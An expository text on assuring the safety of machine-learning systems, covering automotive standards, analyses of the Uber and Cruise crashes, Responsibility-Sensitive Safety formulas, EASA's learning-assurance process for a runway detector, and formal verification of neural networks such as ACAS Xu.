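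The result becomes a safety goal with the same level, such as "the car must not drive on images more than 0.2 seconds old". Engineers divide the goal into hardware and software requirements, for example a time stamp on every image and a command to stop the car if the images are too old. They trace the effects of each part's failure, and also work back from the hazard to find which failures could combine to cause it. At level D, the usual target is for random hardware faults to violate the goal less than once in 10⁸ hours.

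None of this covers the case where the image is sharp but the neural network misses the person. The European Commission's regulation uses "functional safety" for hazards from malfunctions and "operational safety" for hazards without any system fault, such as missed detections, fog, low sun and foreseeable mistakes by other road users.

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards without a fault, is also known as SOTIF. It divides all the scenarios a car could meet into four areas:

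| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a person uses a marked crossing in daylight and the car stops | Area 2: low sun behind a person hides them from the camera |
| Unknown | Area 4: a situation nobody thought of, which the car handles anyway | Area 3: a situation nobody thought of, which the car handles badly |

Engineers first write down what the function should do and which of its behaviours could hurt someone. They then look for triggering conditions, such as glare or unusual clothing. They respond to each hazardous scenario by, for example, adding a sensor, lowering the speed or narrowing the operational design domain. They then repeat the tests, and the scenario moves from area 2 to area 1 once the remaining risk meets a criterion they set beforehand.

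Nobody can list all the hazards in area 3, so engineers search for them with road driving, varied simulations and reports of other companies' accidents. They also set a target for stopping the search, and the zero-failure rule applies here too. To show with 95% confidence that the car meets an unknown hazard less than once in 10,000 hours, it must run for 30,000 hours without meeting one. Some unknown hazards may still remain after that.

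### A pedestrian the design left out

Uber's staff in Tempe knew that people crossed the road away from crossings, but the company's software did not account for this. Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and the operators told the NTSB that they routinely met real ones. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

The software predicted where things would go partly from a typical goal for each class of object. A vehicle's goal was to follow its lane. Pedestrians near a crosswalk could have the goal of crossing, but pedestrians elsewhere had no goal. The software could predict that they would cross only by using their observed movement, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It also discarded an object's movement history every time the classification changed, which happened repeatedly with the woman, who was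 pushing a bicycle.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
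| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the crash, and it then followed another requirement, which delayed braking. To avoid braking violently for false alarms, Uber had programmed the car to wait one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The car did not alert the operator at the start of that second, and she was looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. After that second, the car was still not allowed to brake hard, because Uber permitted hard braking only when it could prevent the crash entirely.

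The car was about 22 m from the woman when the emergency began, and at 43 mph it needed about 27 m to stop at the software's maximum braking of 7 m/s². With immediate full braking, it would still have hit her, but at about 18 mph instead of 39. The software could not brake that hard immediately, because it let braking build up by only 5 m/s² each second and needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the woman's movements.

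After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, to treat crossing the road away from a marked crossing as a possible goal, and to brake hard even when that would only make a crash less severe. In Uber's simulation, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time. The simulation shows that Uber fixed the known case, but it is weak evidence about cases nobody has met yet. The NTSB also found that Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan, which probably helps explain why the operators' knowledge never became a requirement.

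### Commands that are wrong for the moment

Some hazards arise when a car correctly carries out a command at the wrong time. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method for finding such hazards. Engineers begin with the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives, including the software, the brakes, remote staff and the company's managers. For each command, they ask when giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or holding it for the wrong length of time would be unsafe. They then work out why a controller might do that, often because its model of the situation is wrong.

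Here is that step for the command "pull over after a collision":

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Given when it causes harm | The car pulls over with a person underneath it |
| Not given when needed | The car stays in fast traffic with passengers inside |
| Given too early or too late | The car moves before anyone has checked where the victim is |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The car keeps going although something is holding back a wheel |

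On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi did everything in this table except the second row. A human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified this as a side collision. The car was designed to pull over after a side collision instead of making an emergency stop, so it set off again about a twentieth of a second later. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph until a slipping wheel triggered a stop.

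These details come from an outside review that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the main report, and the engineering firm Exponent wrote a technical analysis, which Cruise published with large parts blacked out. Smith (2024) pointed out that the law firm's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors. The review did not cover safety engineering, so Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, examined both documents for safety lessons.

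Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so an analysis of faults alone would not have revealed the problem. The missing requirement concerned what the car must know before moving after a collision. Koopman argues that it should stay still until the position of every vulnerable person is clear, including anyone underneath it. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. Exponent accepted that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and, according to NHTSA, said that a car with the updated software would have stayed where it was.

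Pulling out of traffic is often sensible, and Koopman suggests that Cruise may have favoured it because its stranded cars had been heavily criticised for blocking streets. "Do not block the road" and "do not move after a collision" are both reasonable requirements, but they can conflict, so someone has to decide which takes priority.

The design also lacked a requirement to account for collisions between other road users, which might have prevented the impact. The Cruise car's predictions 4.8 seconds before it hit the woman were consistent with the Nissan hitting her, but its planner considered only conflicts with its own path. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's impact. This seems inconsistent with Exponent's own figures. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and Exponent put the last moment for braking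 at 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car's impact, which leaves more than two seconds to react. The explanation may be in the blacked-out pages.

### A definition exact enough to prove things about

Requirements like Koopman's are still sentences, and engineers can disagree about whether a car has met them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, tried to replace some of them with mathematics. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It formalises the duty of care in law, the obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway cannot guarantee that nobody will hit it, so RSS defines how a car must drive to avoid *causing* a crash. The model has five rules:

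- Do not hit a car from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
- Be careful where you cannot see.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The car behind takes a reaction time ρ to respond, and in the worst case it is accelerating throughout that time. It then brakes until it stops. The distance it needs is

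d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration while reacting, b₁ is the least braking it commits to, and b₂ is the hardest braking it expects from the front car. The first two terms are the distance it covers while reacting, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. The formula compares only the final positions because b₂ is larger than b₁. Once the two cars are moving at the same speed, the gap can only shrink until both have stopped, so it is smallest either at the start or at the end.

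Take two cars at 20 m/s (45 mph), with a reaction time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 3 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and front-car braking of 8 m/s²:

d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 m.

If the rear car commits to braking at 6 m/s² instead, the third term falls to 38.5 and the distance to about 24 m.

RSS treats sideways distance in a similar way. Each car may drift towards the other during the reaction time and must then cancel its sideways motion. A car moving towards its neighbour at sideways speed u, with greatest sideways acceleration a′ and sideways braking b′, covers

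s = uρ + ½a′ρ² + (u + a′ρ)² / (2b′).

The gap must be at least s for one car plus s for the other, plus a small margin μ because no car holds a perfectly straight line.

Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a situation is dangerous only when the lengthwise and sideways gaps are both too small. The required response depends on which gap became unsafe last. If it was the lengthwise gap, as when one car follows another, the rear car must start braking within the reaction time. If it was the sideways gap, as when cars are side by side, both must stop moving towards each other. When several cars are nearby, the car works out a limit for each and obeys the strictest. RSS adjusts the definitions where one road has priority over another. If another driver breaks the rules, the car must also take evasive action when it can do so safely.

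The proof covers dangerous situations one at a time. A collision cannot happen before the situation becomes dangerous, and from that moment the required response prevents one until the gap is safe again or the cars have stopped. So if every car on the road complied, there would be no collisions.

### What the formula leaves to people

The difference between 43 m and 24 m comes entirely from the assumption about how hard the following car will brake. With cars 5 m long, a lane at 20 m/s carries about 1,500 cars an hour at the longer distance and 2,500 at the shorter. But if a car following at 24 m can brake at only 4 m/s² because the road is wet, it hits the stopped car ahead at about 12 m/s (28 mph). The proof is still valid, but its assumption about braking was false.

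Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. If a car assumed that the one in front could stop instantly, it would need a 68 m gap in the first example, and traffic could not flow normally. They argue that regulators should set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads. A later industry standard, IEEE 2846, lists the assumptions about other road users that such models must consider, but does not set their values.

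Another objection is that RSS takes the positions and speeds of everything around the car as given. In Tempe the software had the wrong path for the woman until 1.2 seconds before impact, and in San Francisco it did not know that anyone was under the car, so even a perfect formula would have worked from bad information. The Mobileye researchers answer that engineers can test perception separately, against recorded data, and use at least two independent sensing systems. If each makes a dangerous error once in 30,000 hours, both should fail together only about once in a billion hours. They estimate that about 100,000 hours of data would be enough. Butler and Finelli warned against this kind of multiplication in 1993, and heavy rain or an unusually shaped object could defeat both systems at once.

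*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) made the narrower complaint that RSS expresses its rules as equations of motion but not in formal logic, so nobody could derive their consequences rigorously. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) largely answers this for following distance. It describes RSS in a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, and proves that there are no lengthwise collisions. The proof also carries over to the Python code generated from the model. The proof does not cover sideways movement, which matters when a vehicle cuts in.

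RSS is also about blame, so a car can satisfy it and still be in many crashes. The fifth rule reduces this problem by requiring the car to try to make up for other people's mistakes. Even so, never causing a crash is a different goal from minimising injuries, and someone has to choose between them when they conflict.

### How safe, and how polite

There is no agreement on how safe is safe enough. The European Commission's regulation defines "unreasonable risk" as a higher overall risk than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, so a car as dangerous as a human driver would pass that test. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumed that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, with one death per 10⁹ hours of driving instead of one per 10⁶. If robotaxis already halved deaths, delaying them until they met that target would lead to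 more deaths. But a lower total can also hide a higher risk for some people. Suppose a fleet cuts total deaths from 100 to 50, while pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 25. Pedestrians, who never chose to ride in the cars, would be worse off. The International Transport Forum wants regulators to look at such shifts in risk as well as overall comparisons, and to discuss acceptable risk with the public.

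It also matters which human driver the car has to match. Britain has chosen a "competent and careful" driver, and some regulators use reference models with a fixed reaction time and braking force. Koopman criticises Exponent for changing its standard in the Cruise analysis. The car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks. Exponent in effect judged the decision to speed up by the standard of a very capable machine, and the later impact partly by what a reasonable human could have avoided. A company that wants credit for superhuman prediction should probably have to meet a superhuman standard for braking too.

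Courtesy and road-sense are even harder to write down. According to *Algorithmic Ethics*, the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. The RSS formulas do not cover when to let a bus pull out or how to keep clear of a fire crew. Cruise's cars had repeatedly got in the way of emergency services before the October crash. Ships have a similar problem, because their collision rules rely on good seamanship. A developer could train a network to imitate polite drivers, but again nobody would have specified its behaviour.

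The Mobileye researchers reject a rule that a car must never make another driver slow down, because a car that changed lanes only into gaps that left everyone else undisturbed would block traffic. Under UN Regulation No. 79, which covers steering assistance, an automatic lane change should not make the car behind brake harder than 3 m/s². There is no agreed figure for how long a car should wait for a pedestrian hesitating at the kerb.

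## Evidence about data and training: aviation's approach

Nobody can write a complete description of how a runway looks in every light and from every angle. Engineers who train a neural network to find runways therefore use photographs to specify much of what written requirements would specify in ordinary software. Aviation regulators want evidence about those photographs and about every step from them to the network in the aircraft. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, calls this *learning assurance*. It means planned work to show that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the learned component meets its requirements and works on new inputs.

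EASA set out the process in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It checked that the guidance was practical by applying it to the camera-based landing aid it had studied with Daedalean in 2020. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, reported on flight tests of the same system in 2022.

The landing aid is for small aircraft using hard runways by day in good visibility. A neural network finds the runway in a 512-by-512-pixel camera image and locates its four corners. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position from the corners, smooths the result over successive images, and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path.

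### The runway detector goes through the W

EASA draws its process as a W instead of a V. On the first downstroke, engineers write requirements and prepare data. They train the network at the bottom and verify it on the way up to the middle peak. On the second downstroke, they convert the network for the flight computer, and on the last upstroke they test the converted version.

| Step | Work on the runway detector | Evidence |
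|---|---|---|
| Function requirements | State how accurately it must find the corners, and in what conditions | Reviewed requirements and a list of operating conditions |
| Data requirements | Set rules for images, labels and the separation of data sets | Data quality requirements |
| Data preparation | Film approaches, mark corners, check coverage | Traceable images, label checks, coverage analysis |
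| Training | Adjust the weights and compare candidate networks | Design, settings and training curves |
| Verification of the trained network | Run unseen images, then add noise, fog and unsuitable inputs | Test results and a bound on the error |
| Conversion | Freeze the weights and adapt the network to flight hardware | A list of changes and their effects |
| Verification on the flight computer | Repeat the tests, then test with the camera and other systems | Results from the hardware that will fly |
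| Final check | Confirm that the tests cover all requirements and conditions | A review of the verification itself |

The operating conditions for the runway detector include altitude, distance, sideways position, approach angle, time of day, weather, and image brightness and contrast. EASA distinguishes the conditions in which the whole landing aid operates from those for which engineers design the network. If the network is designed for a narrower range of conditions, the landing aid needs a way to detect when it is outside that range.

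Engineers measure detection by recall (the share of real runways the network finds) and precision (the share of its detections that are real runways). They also need a limit on errors in where the network places the runway's corners. Suppose a runway 30 m wide appears 40 pixels wide from 1,500 m away. If the network marks it one pixel too wide, the software will place the aircraft about 37 m too close and, on a normal 3° approach, about 2 m too low. Engineers can work backwards from a tolerable position error to a tolerable pixel error. The FAA report includes an analysis of how corner errors affect the position estimate. However, the Daedalean projects did not include complete written requirements, which EASA says would be central to a real assessment.

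The data requirements cover where each image came from, how people labelled it, and how it was processed. Daedalean collected its data with the same type of camera the system would use in flight, because a different camera could introduce its own errors. Several people independently labelled and checked the corners, and they inspected samples according to ISO 2859-1, a standard originally meant for accepting batches of goods.

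Engineers divide the images into three sets. They train the network on one, use a validation set to choose between versions, and keep a test set for the end. Successive frames from one landing are almost identical, so a random split would put near-copies of the training images in the test set. Daedalean split the data by runway and landing instead, so the network was also tested on runways it had not trained on. A separate group prepared the test set, and nobody labelled it until testing began.

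### Complete and representative data

Data are complete if they cover all the conditions in which the network must work, and representative if those conditions appear in the proportions that aircraft will meet. EASA suggests dividing the range of conditions into boxes and counting the images in each one. Dividing each of the eight conditions listed for the runway detector into five ranges makes 5⁸ = 390,625 boxes. Ten images in every box would require 3.9 million images, although some combinations are impossible.

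Checking two conditions at a time, such as distance and weather, is more manageable. EASA asks for performance tests that cover all such pairs. The 28 pairs have 25 boxes each, or 700 in total. Testing pairs can still miss a problem that appears only when the sun is low, the air is hazy and the runway is far away.

To check representativeness, engineers can use standard statistical tests to compare, for example, the altitudes in the data with those expected in service. But a few measurements do not fully describe an image, and EASA accepts that nobody can list every possible background. A data set could match on all eight conditions and still contain no runway next to a straight canal. EASA therefore also suggests using a program to estimate whether a set of images comes from the expected conditions. The program must accept images from within those conditions and reject all others, but engineers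 can test whether it rejects images only on those they have thought of.

Inputs are easier to describe when they consist of only a few numbers. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applied EASA's steps to a network that compresses collision-avoidance tables, and described the network's operating conditions in more detail than earlier work had. For images, an EU research project on approving machine learning concluded that assessing completeness takes several methods and much expert judgement in each case.

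The two goals can also conflict. If one approach in a thousand happens in haze at dusk, a representative set of 20,000 images has about 20 such images. That is too few to train a model or measure its miss rate for those conditions, but adding thousands more makes the set unrepresentative. A sensible compromise is to train on extra images of rare conditions, keep a representative test set for the overall error rate, and test the rare conditions separately.

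### Training, conversion and freezing

During training, engineers record the network's design, its starting weights, the settings and the error after each round. They then repeat the training on slightly different selections of images. If the results change a lot, the network probably depends too much on a few images. Daedalean used this method to choose its type of network.

Engineers then run the trained network on the test set, followed by noisy images, images taken in bad weather, images from outside its intended conditions, and inputs constructed to cause errors. Daedalean also used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the output. These could show, for example, that the network was relying on a hangar beside the runway. EASA warns that engineers who find a fault and retrain the network may need a new test set, because they have used the old one to improve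 the network.

Next, the network has to fit on a computer in the aircraft. Engineers remove the parts used only in training, turn the weights into constants, and may store them less precisely. With 8 bits, for example, a weight between −1 and 1 can take only 256 values, about 0.008 apart. If a change like this affects the network's behaviour, EASA requires engineers to verify it as part of the learning process. They also run the test images again on the converted network and explain any differences.

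Existing aviation guidance does not fully cover graphics processors, which run most neural networks, because calculations can interfere with each other and their timing can vary. Daedalean's flight tests used uncertified commercial hardware, so they did not complete the last part of the W. For a real product, the plan was to do most of the verification on the converted network and rely as little as possible on the training software. This would catch any mistakes in the training tools that showed up in the tests.

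Engineers freeze the weights so that the network in service is the one they tested. If it continued to learn, its behaviour could change after every flight, and two aircraft could soon have different networks. EASA does not currently accept systems that learn in service. Freezing does not prevent distribution shift, though. If airports introduce new runway markings, for example, a frozen network may perform worse.

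Companies often start with a network that someone else has trained on general photographs. EASA allows this, but wants the company to compare the network's original purpose and conditions with the new ones, and to test the network on the company's own data. When the supplier's records are inadequate, the company has to produce the missing evidence itself, which could be difficult if the supplier will not release the training data.

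### How far the test results apply

All this evidence is meant to predict how the network will perform on future images. The *generalisation gap* is the difference between its error rates in development and in service. EASA wants companies to calculate a *generalisation bound*, a limit on that gap that holds with a stated probability.

One kind of bound uses the size of the training set and the flexibility of the network. Flexibility is measured by the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of examples that networks of that design could sort into two classes in every possible way. The more flexible the design, the more easily it can memorise examples instead of learning something general. With n training images and a probability δ that the bound fails, the formula EASA gives is

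gap < √[(d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n].

For a modest network with d = 1 million, limiting the gap to 1 percentage point would take about 124 billion images. EASA accepts that such bounds are usually too loose to be useful for large networks.

The alternative is to treat the test like an opinion poll. Each image is either right or wrong, and the network's size does not matter. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the measured error rate differs from the true one by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²), where n is now the number of test images. Setting this to 5% gives

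n = ln(40) / (2ε²) ≈ 1.84 / ε².

An estimate within 1 percentage point takes about 18,000 images, and one within 0.01 point takes about 184 million. If engineers test 100 versions on the same images and pick the best, they need about 41,000 images for an estimate within 1 point.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate, so it requires more data than necessary when errors are rare. By the zero-failure rule, 30,000 independent images without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the network misses fewer than 0.01% of runways. But a camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a miss rate of 0.01% would still mean 3.6 misses an hour. The software that combines successive images can compensate for an isolated miss, but not for a long run of misses.

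Long runs are likely because flight images are not independent. A two-minute approach at ten images a second produces 1,200 images of the same runway, in the same weather, through the same lens. If m images come from one approach and the correlation between their errors is ρ, they are worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent images. With ρ = 0.5, all 1,200 are worth about two, and an estimate within 1 point would take about 9,200 approaches. With ρ = 0.1, it would take about 1,900. Several approaches to the same runway are also related, so the real requirement may be higher still.

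The formulas also assume that the test images come from the same mix of conditions as the images in service. If all the test flights were in summer, the formulas could not give a valid bound for snow, however many flights there were. Generalisation bounds therefore depend on evidence that the data are representative, which still rests largely on expert judgement.

### Stricter rules for more dangerous functions

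EASA adjusts its requirements to both the assurance level and the AI level, which are largely independent because a function that only gives the pilot information can still be safety-critical. For each objective, EASA specifies whether the company must meet it, must also have someone independent confirm that it has, or may decide for itself whether to meet it. For safety-related functions, the test set must not share any images with the training or validation sets, though EASA may accept some overlap for less critical functions. Higher AI levels mainly add requirements about how people and the system work together, such as how the pilot supervises and overrides it.

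The runway detector has the lowest AI level, 1A, because it only displays information. Connecting it to an autopilot would raise the AI level to 2 or higher and could make its failures more serious. EASA's example assumes that even without an autopilot, the detector could contribute to a "hazardous" failure, one category below catastrophic. On an airliner, software that could contribute to such a failure normally needs assurance level B, and for now EASA will not accept learned components at levels A or B. A small aircraft may need only level C for the same kind of failure.

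In conventional systems, engineers can sometimes develop a part to a lower level of rigour if an independent part provides a backup. EASA does not allow this reduction for the parts of a learned component. It restricts networks that learn from unlabelled data further, allowing them only at level D.

### Where the rules stand

The concept paper is not binding. EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, from November 2025, is the first step towards turning it into rules that also meet the EU AI Act's requirements. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reported that the consultation would close in February 2026, and that the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon had helped to develop the proposal. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) said a second proposal would follow in 2026. The second proposal is meant to fit the general requirements into the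 rules for each part of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists 17 sets of rules that need changes, from airworthiness to ground handling.

The second proposal was not on the list of recent AI work that EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference, but a proposed third issue of the concept paper, from June, was. EASA said this version adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and AI level 3. The consultation on it ended in August.

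The industry's own document is also late. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on ARP6983/ED-324, a joint text that would give companies a recognised way to develop learned components. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments on a draft and a target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The first issue covers only networks trained on labelled data before use, and only up to level C. It excludes information security and human factors.

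In the United States, the FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which are fixed before use, from "learning" systems, which change in service, and favours starting with less critical uses. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a final report in the US transport department's archive, calls for new standards and certification processes specific to AI. The report appeared in June 2026, but the research ended in September 2024, so it is not evidence about the latest methods.

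Regulators can approve individual products under special conditions, so it is hard to be certain whether any has certified a learned safety-critical function for an aircraft. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* proposes such conditions because the usual specifications for small aircraft do not adequately cover machine learning. It seems unlikely that any regulator has yet certified a learned function whose failure could destroy an aircraft, since EASA does not yet accept such functions and the industry's draft does not cover them.

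### Similar methods for cars and other systems

The car industry's closest equivalent is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, which adds guidance on AI to the existing standards for faults (ISO 26262) and for hazards that arise without a fault (ISO 21448). Like EASA's process, it covers data, training, verification and monitoring in service. It doesn't set a single acceptable error rate for learned components, so manufacturers must derive targets from each vehicle's safety requirements.

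The University of York's method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), is not specific to any industry and has six stages covering scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, engineers write an argument for why the evidence is good enough, and these arguments form the safety case for the learned component. This makes the reasoning behind the evidence easier to challenge than EASA's list of objectives does, though the list makes it easier to see which evidence is missing. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, which describes the process at the core of the joint aviation text, compared several such approaches.

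### Can a sound process produce an unsound network?

The main objection to learning assurance is that a company can follow every step and still get a bad network. Suppose every runway in the data has large painted numbers, and the network learns to rely on them. The labels could be perfect, the records complete and the test results excellent, and the network could still fail at an airfield where the paint has worn off. The company would still have followed the process, because nobody would have thought to list worn paint as a condition.

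One reply is that conventional software assurance has the same weakness, because a team can meet every objective of DO-178C and still make a mistake. Learning assurance also includes direct evidence from testing the finished network on unseen runways and on the flight computer.

This reply is only partly convincing. Reviewers can read conventional code and follow each requirement through it, and decades of service support the belief that careful development produces reliable programs. Learned components have neither advantage. EASA cites limited operating experience as one reason for excluding levels A and B, which suggests that it does not consider the process sufficient by itself.

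SAE International and EUROCAE take a more practical position. They judge a learned component's safety by whether it meets performance thresholds with an accepted error rate, so the rest of the aircraft has to cope with the remaining errors. EASA likewise asks for extra protection, such as a conventional backup, when a company cannot fully meet the objectives for learning and explainability. In the runway example, it assumed that Daedalean could meet them all and needed no extra protection. That seems generous, given that the projects had not written complete requirements. The pilot is landing by day in clear weather and can compare the display with the runway outside, which probably does more to make this use safe than the training records do.

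## Mathematical proof about neural networks

Learning assurance relies mostly on tests, and tests cover only the inputs that engineers try. For some networks, engineers can also prove that the output is acceptable for every input in a stated range. This works best when the input is a few numbers rather than a photograph. Much of the research has therefore used an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises when to turn.

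The designers of ACAS Xu worked out the best advice for many situations in advance and stored it in a lookup table. The table took up more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it. Together the networks take up less than 3 MB.

Each network takes five inputs: the distance ρ and direction θ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds v₁ of the aircraft and v₂ of the intruder. It scores five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5° per second and a strong one is 3° per second. The system chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on its previous advisory and the time left before the two aircraft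 lose vertical separation.

### A property in words and symbols

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote down ten properties that the networks ought to have and built a program to check them. Property 3 is that if the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network never advises "clear of conflict". In symbols, for every input with

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v₁ ≥ 980 and v₂ ≥ 960,

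the scores must satisfy

s(clear) > min(s(weak left), s(weak right), s(strong left), s(strong right)).

Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians, so a ψ of 3.14 means the aircraft are flying in opposite directions. Testing ten values of each input would take 100,000 runs and still leave gaps. A verifier instead searches for an input that breaks the condition, and either finds one, called a counterexample, or shows that none exists. Reluplex showed that property 3 holds for all 42 networks to which the property applies.

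A counterexample does not always mean that the network is wrong. Under property 2, "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. This property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later decided that this was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. A counterexample to property 8 exposed a real disagreement with the lookup table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. A proof verifies only that a network satisfies a stated property, so someone still has to judge whether the property is the right one.

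### How a verifier covers every input

The networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we knew which case applied to each unit, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and a standard algorithm called the simplex method could check it quickly. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which makes 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

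Reluplex puts off choosing between the cases for as long as it can. It starts with trial values that may break the ReLU rule at some units, and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into the two cases for a unit only after repairing that unit five times. Each split narrows the possible values elsewhere, and splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. Even so, checking property 3 took nearly eight hours over its 42 networks. Checking property 1 took more than four days on 41 networks and ran out of time on four others.

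Newer verifiers start by calculating bounds on the output. A network with two units is enough to show how:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose an aircraft is x metres from a centreline, where x is between −1 and 1, negative to the left and positive to the right. The output y is then its distance from the line, regardless of side. We want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method, interval bounds, works out the range of each unit separately. Both h₁ and h₂ can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property, although the true maximum of y is 1. The method does not take into account that both units have the same input x. They cannot both be 1, because h₁ is 1 only when x is 1, and h₂ is 1 only when x is −1.

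Now split on the first unit:

- If it is active, x lies between 0 and 1. Then −x is never positive, so h₂ is 0 and y is between 0 and 1.
- If it is inactive, x lies between −1 and 0. Then h₁ is 0, h₂ is between 0 and 1, and y is again between 0 and 1.

The property holds in both cases, so it holds for every x. Splitting on one unit also determined the state of the other, an effect that made Reluplex practical.

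The CROWN family of verifiers keeps x in the calculation by bounding each unit with straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is never above (x + 1)/2, and h₂ is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without any split. In a deep network the bounds become looser from layer to layer, so these verifiers still have to split, or "branch". The leading one, α,β-CROWN, adjusts its lines to make the bounds as tight as possible, tightens them further using the conditions from each split, and works through many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

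### What the tools can verify now

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and a main set of 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 94% of them. The ACAS Xu questions have become easy. Three tools answered all 186, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds or less for many of them, though it ran on much better hardware than Reluplex had.

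The table shows the winner's results on some of the other networks.

| Network | Size | Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 weights | Conditions on the advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 weights | Estimate stays within limits or changes in the right direction | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million weights | Same label after small pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
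| Simplified object detector (YOLO) | 52 × 52-pixel images | Still finds the object after small pixel changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 weights | Same label after small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million weights | Same label after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

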